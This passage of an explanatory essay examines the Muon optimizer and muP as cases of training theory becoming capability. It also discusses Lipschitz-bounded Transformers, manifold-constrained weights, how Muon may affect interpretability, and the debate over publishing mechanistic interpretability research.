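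By contrast, UVᵀ is the steepest-descent step under the spectral norm for any loss function, including those on which Muon does badly. This explains Muon's speed only if the loss allows equally large steps in every singular direction, which Wu and colleagues' measurements contradict. The implicit constraint also follows mathematically from the update rule, so it doesn't show whether a limit of 1/λ is good for the model.

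The best-supported explanation of Muon's speed is that gradient steps are too large in the gradient's strongest directions relative to the others, and orthogonalization corrects much of this imbalance. This explanation fits the gain from compressing the singular values, the lower curvature along Muon's updates and the success of SAMuon. It also implies that making all the singular values equal is only a convenient approximation to the best update. The norm-based derivation gave no reason to expect this.

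## What does this case add to muP about theory becoming capability?

muP was already an example of mathematical theory that helped companies train larger models. Muon is a second example, and some of the same people worked on both. The pair bears on the debate about capability spillover, the use of research done for understanding or safety to build stronger AI systems. How much it shows depends on what each theory contributed and what its authors wanted from it.

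| | muP | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Limits of infinitely wide networks | Steepest descent under the spectral norm |
| Authors' aim | To describe feature learning, then to make large models easier to tune | To design better and more scalable training methods |
| What the theory delivered | Rules for copying settings from small models to large ones | An update rule and a practical way to compute it |
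| Benefit | A search for settings that took 7% as much compute as the final run | About 9–29% fewer training tokens than well-tuned AdamW, for dense models of about a billion parameters |
| Time from theory to large run | Less than two years, to 6.7 billion parameters | Less than a year, to a trillion parameters |
| Engineering in between | Rules for Adam, a new attention scale, a software package | A faster polynomial, weight decay, update scaling, QK-Clip, distribution across GPUs |
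| Openness | Public papers and code | Public papers, code and competition logs |
| Users | Microsoft and OpenAI researchers in the first tests; later Cerebras | Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek |

### Cheaper tuning and a better update

The benefits of muP and Muon add together. If a final training run uses 100 units of compute, muP lets a developer find good settings with about 7 more, and Muon might cut the run to between 71 and 91. Muon's gain depends partly on muP, since Qiu and colleagues found that the gain shrank rapidly in larger models unless the settings scaled correctly.

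Both groups of theorists wanted practical results. Yang and Hu's 2020 paper was mainly about understanding wide networks, but *Tensor Programs V* presents hyperparameter transfer as the "first major practical payoff" of that work. It lists better final models and an easier move from small experiments to large ones as benefits, along with tuning that takes less compute. From the start, Bernstein's work aimed to improve training. In *Metrized deep learning*, a 2024 MIT lecture, he asked why researchers build neural networks "like lego" but do not build the theory that way. He proposed to work out how sensitive each layer's output is to its weights and inputs, and then derive the same for combinations of layers.

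People who wanted to improve training helped to improve Muon, so it was not an accidental by-product of safety research. muP comes closer to being one, because its theory began as an explanation, but its inventors looked for the application themselves.

Muon needed more engineering than muP did, and people outside the theory group did most of it. Even so, it reached a much larger model in less time. Public code probably helped, as did the number of companies training very large models by 2025. Moonshot also published its fixes, so its competitors could use them.

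### Where the theorists went

muP came from industry, and Yang had moved from Microsoft to xAI by 2023. Bernstein moved from a university to a company. He and Newhouse both gave MIT as their affiliation in July 2025. Two months later, Bernstein was the author of Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a research post for the AI company of that name.

The post also shows how openly people in this field exchange ideas. Bernstein had solved one case of a problem about constrained weights and posted the general case online as an open question. Jianlin Su, who co-wrote Moonshot's Moonlight paper, found a solution in the summer of 2025. Bernstein used an early version of it, along with related work by Franz Cesista, to develop his own method. These moves and exchanges suggest that companies find the theory valuable, though they do not show how much capability it has produced.

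### Is theory a dependable source of capability?

On one reading, theory that explains training will usually lead to stronger models, because training makes models capable. muP supports this reading better than Muon does. muP's rules change the initial weights and learning rates of several kinds of layer together, and *Tensor Programs V* stresses that correcting one setting is not enough. In its tests, wide Transformers with standard scaling, even at their best learning rate, did worse than muP versions. Someone adjusting one setting at a time could easily have missed the right combination.

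Muon supports the reading less well because the theory suggested a good update but did not correctly explain why it is fast. If equal singular values are only a convenient approximation to the best update, the theorists were partly lucky. A theory can still be useful by narrowing a vast number of possible update rules to a few promising candidates.

Two successes are also too few to show that theory is dependable. No one has counted the attempts, so the success rate could be two in four or two in two hundred. The two cases aren't independent either, since Yang and Bernstein wrote the spectral condition paper together and the muP paper acknowledges discussions with Bernstein. Both results may have come from a small group with good judgement about which problems to work on, which would make them weaker evidence about theory in general.

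### Do the competition and the engineers deserve the credit?

On a rival reading, most of the credit belongs to the NanoGPT speedrun and Moonshot's engineers. Orthogonalized updates spread only after Jordan's team made them fast and tested them in public, and Muon needed Moonshot's fixes for longer runs. On this view, researchers produce many plausible ideas but rarely have a trustworthy way to find the few that work.

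The speedrun has since added a track that tests optimizers more directly. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes the track as fixing the model, data and architecture. Competitors try to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate and initial weights. Muon is the reference optimizer and the starting point for most entries.

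Prime Intellect also ran AI coding agents on this track. One of them, Codex, kept running but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. This fits the idea that a benchmark helps improve a known design but does not supply new ones, although one agent's behaviour is weak evidence.

The competition explains why people trusted Muon and why its details were good, but not where the update or the Newton–Schulz method came from. Explaining success by competition also fits muP poorly, since muP's inventors derived its scaling rules before any large test and no public contest selected them. The two cases support different conclusions about how theory becomes useful, because muP's theory gave nearly the finished rule, while Muon's gave a starting point that needed a lot of testing.

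### Does the theory make training more predictable?

A more hopeful reading is that the same theory helps safety by making training more predictable and easier to control. muP offers some support for this. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained four-layer GPT-3-style models with widths from 256 to 32,768, all with the same settings. Each wider model did at least as well as the narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief period early on. A developer can therefore detect a faulty implementation early by checking whether a wider model is falling behind.

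This kind of predictability lets developers forecast the loss and stability of training, but not whether the finished model will deceive its users or help them build weapons. It also makes large runs less risky for the companies that pay for them, which encourages larger runs. To serve safety more directly, the theory would have to give guarantees about the trained model's behaviour.

### Transformers with a limit on sensitivity

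One such guarantee is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A function f has Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs. If K is 10, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.1. For a single matrix, the smallest such K is its spectral norm when we measure vectors by their length. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so if each of 12 layers can double a difference, the network can enlarge it by a factor of 4,096.

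Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, including Bernstein and Cesista, enforced such a bound throughout training in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). The paper lists AI safety protocols among the possible uses, along with robot control, privacy and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

Muon helps because the spectral norm of its update is known in advance, provided that the orthogonalizing polynomial never exceeds one. Newhouse and colleagues used this fact to design a method called spectral soft cap. After each step, it applies two polynomials in turn to every singular value x of the weights:

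p₁(x) = x − αx³ and p₂(x) = x + αx³.

The second nearly cancels the first when x is small but not when it is large. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, one of 0.5 by about 0.2%, and one of 0.1 hardly at all. Ordinary weight decay would shrink all three by the same percentage. The researchers prove that a suitable α always offsets the growth from Muon's step, so the weights never exceed the chosen limit. They give no such guarantee for AdamW, because its update has no fixed spectral norm.

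In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and two-million-parameter Transformers, Muon reached lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two image classifiers that were each about 45% accurate on normal CIFAR-10 images. The first was trained using Muon with the soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the second was trained using AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. As the attacks grew stronger, the first network's accuracy fell more slowly. The networks differed in both the optimizer and the constraint, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from Muon.

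The guarantee becomes much more expensive in a language model. The team modified the NanoGPT speedrun model, with 145 million parameters, and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms at most 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
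| Weight norms at most 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Weight norms at most 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was barely half as accurate as the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as many tokens and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, an input change of 10⁻²⁶⁰ could move the output by 10,000, so the guarantee isn't useful. The team also removed several features that help the speedrun model learn quickly, so the bound isn't the only difference between the models being compared.

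The constraints did have a practical benefit. Activations stayed small, and training was stable without the normalization layers and limits on attention scores that large models usually need. Without the constraints, training the same architecture diverged. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind could prevent loss spikes in very large runs, where Moonshot used QK-Clip, but they have not tested this. They also note that their calculation may greatly overstate the true sensitivity, since the activations they measured were far below the worst case.

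Even a tight bound would cover only part of what safety requires. Each token's embedding has an RMS size of at most 1, so replacing one word with another can change the embedding by up to 2. With a bound of 10, the output could change by up to 20. The guarantee is useful against tiny changes to a numerical input, such as the pixels of an image, but it offers little protection when a user rewords a question, and it doesn't address whether an answer is honest.

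### Weights confined to a surface

*Modular Manifolds* proposes a stricter form of control that keeps the weights on a chosen surface, or manifold, throughout training. In the simplest case, a weight vector w must keep length one. The optimizer removes the part of the gradient along w, takes a step of length η against the rest, and rescales the result to length one. For example, if w = (1, 0), the gradient is (3, 4) and η = 0.1, the optimizer drops the 3 and moves w to (1, −0.1). Rescaling gives about (0.995, −0.0995).

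Bernstein constrains each weight matrix W to the Stiefel manifold, the surface on which all singular values equal one. Manifold Muon uses the update A that lowers the loss most, to first order, while keeping the spectral norm of A at most η and A tangent to the surface, which means that AᵀW + WᵀA = 0. This A has no simple formula, so the method approximates it iteratively at every step. It then orthogonalizes the weights themselves to bring them back to the surface.

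Bernstein expects manifold Muon to have several benefits, including weights that cannot explode and easier Lipschitz guarantees. His evidence so far is what he calls a very small test, in which he trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for three passes through the data and averaged the results over three random seeds. Manifold Muon had higher training and test accuracy than AdamW but took more time per step. The test did not include ordinary Muon, so it does not show that the manifold constraint itself helped.

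The post leaves open which surfaces would suit attention heads and embeddings, and whether strict constraints are the right approach. Its stated goal is to make training as "principled and automatic" as running a trained network, which would help both safety researchers and anyone building more capable models. So far, the claim that spectral theory serves safety rests on small robustness tests and on plans, while its contribution to capability includes a trillion-parameter model.

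### Are Muon-trained models easier to interpret?

Muon could also affect safety by changing how easily mechanistic interpretability researchers can work out which computations a model performs and what its activations represent. No known study has directly tested whether Muon-trained models are easier or harder to interpret than AdamW-trained ones, but several studies show that the optimizer changes what a network learns or where the network stores what it learns.

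*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang et al., 2026) found that models trained with Muon handled corrupted images and text better than those trained with Adam or SGD, and that their features were more useful for new tasks. The paper also proved that, in a simplified classification problem, Muon's features have a higher effective rank, meaning that they make substantial use of more directions.

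This could help or hinder interpretation. Features that share fewer directions may interfere less, but there may be more directions to examine. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) also confirms Moonshot's finding that Muon evens out the singular values of the weights. A method that inspects only the strongest directions of a weight matrix would therefore capture less of a Muon-trained model. If all the singular values were equal, the top tenth would account for a tenth of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

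The optimizer can also determine which of two features a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the training images contained two features that each predicted the correct label. When the features disagreed on test images, a network trained with Muon relied more on the feature in the pixels, while a network trained with SGD relied more on the other. Which optimizer was better at avoiding misleading features depended on the data.

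Other properties stay the same when the optimizer changes. *TAPIOCA* (2026) compares small models trained with Adam to small models trained with Muon, and finds that pruning, or removing parts of a network, could improve both. Both had redundant parts, but the optimizer affected where they were. Adam had the lower loss in these tests.

When interpretability researchers find a small circuit in an Adam-trained network, it may reflect the optimizer as well as the task, according to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). The paper studied networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Networks trained with Adam concentrated the computation in a few units. Learning rules that balanced the units kept more of them in use, although the network learned the same algorithm. The experiments were not specifically about Muon, but they are a good reason to check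 whether important interpretability findings hold in Muon-trained models.

### Should researchers publish what they learn about networks?

Some AI safety researchers worry that interpretability could speed up AI development in the way that muP and Muon did. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways this could happen. An attempt to make a network easier to understand could also make it more capable, a finding could inspire someone else's new design, or interpretability tools could help developers test and improve models faster.

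They knew of two papers that fitted the second description. Both cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 blog post, examines H3 and Hyena, two architectures whose papers acknowledge this influence. Both were meant to process long texts with less computation than standard attention. According to the post, neither is likely to bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter recalls that concern about H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their piece.

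Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that researchers should decide case by case whether to publish. Publication brings feedback and newcomers, and helps people build on each other's work. But no one can withdraw an idea once it is public, and a few discoveries may account for most of the harm and most of the good. They suggest that researchers first share work that could greatly advance capabilities with a small trusted group, and publish the rest widely. They consider basic insights into networks riskier than methods for detecting a particular feature, because such insights can lead to new architectures or training methods.

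The people they consulted disagreed widely:

- Richard, who gave only his first name, thought that researchers should publish almost all of this work and had more important things to worry about.
- Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. He also noted that methods for making models more interpretable usually make them less capable.
- Neel Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than publication rules, and feared that secrecy would paralyse a field that still had much to learn.
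- Nate Soares wanted, ideally, a large research community that shares its results internally, keeps them from the outside world and does not use them to advance capabilities.

One commenter gave a general reason to expect spillover, which is that neural network theory is "all one tech tree". On this view, understanding a network deeply enough lets people both control and improve it, just as quantum mechanics led to both reactors and bombs. By the same reasoning, interpretability had added little to capability by 2023 only because it was not yet good enough. Hobbhahn and Chan also think the two benefits probably grow together.

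Replies in favour of publishing argued that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so an open result should help the smaller field more in relative terms. They also argued that interpretability consists partly of software, which improves when many people use it. One contributor would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models. James Payor answered that people find it easier to improve networks than to understand them, so developers will quickly use any extra understanding to build systems that are again hard to understand.

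Some researchers regard this kind of spillover as a goal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that studies of attention have already led to fundamental improvements in models, and urges researchers to look for methods for turning analysis into improvements.

Keeping Muon secret would probably only have delayed it, since its main ingredients were already public. The open exchange that followed the 2024 paper sped up adoption, which is what worries people who favour restricted sharing.

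### Why activation sizes say little about reading features

muP and Muon are weak evidence about most interpretability research, because their theory concerns how large activations are and how much they change, whereas interpretability asks what they represent. Suppose that a layer represents "French" as (1, 0) and "plural" as (0, 1), so each unit has a clear meaning. Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Now both units respond to both properties, and neither has a clear meaning alone. Yet every vector has kept its length.

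In a linear network, we can make this change without affecting the output. If Q is a rotation, then

W₂W₁ = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁).

The new matrices have the same singular values as the old ones, so the readable and unreadable networks either both meet the spectral condition or both fail it. Muon, unlike AdamW, would also train both the same way, because its update rotates with the gradient. This suggests that individual units might be harder to read under Muon, at least where no nonlinear function gives them a special role, but the idea needs testing.

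The two kinds of research also differ in how directly their results apply to training new models. A rule about update sizes applies to almost any network, whatever its data, and a developer can add it to a training program in a few lines. Researchers who discover that one direction in one model represents French do not learn from this how to train the next model.

A theory about features can also lead to a tool for identifying them. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts the history of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by letting the features overlap. Anthropic studied this in toy networks whose true features were known. That work led to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate a language model's activations into interpretable features.

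H3 and Hyena are better evidence than Muon about spillover from interpretability to capabilities, because they show that research on a model's internal mechanisms can still inspire new designs. muP and Muon are more relevant to interpretability research that studies training itself, such as work on why an optimizer produces one circuit rather than another. A reliable answer to that question could become a new training rule.
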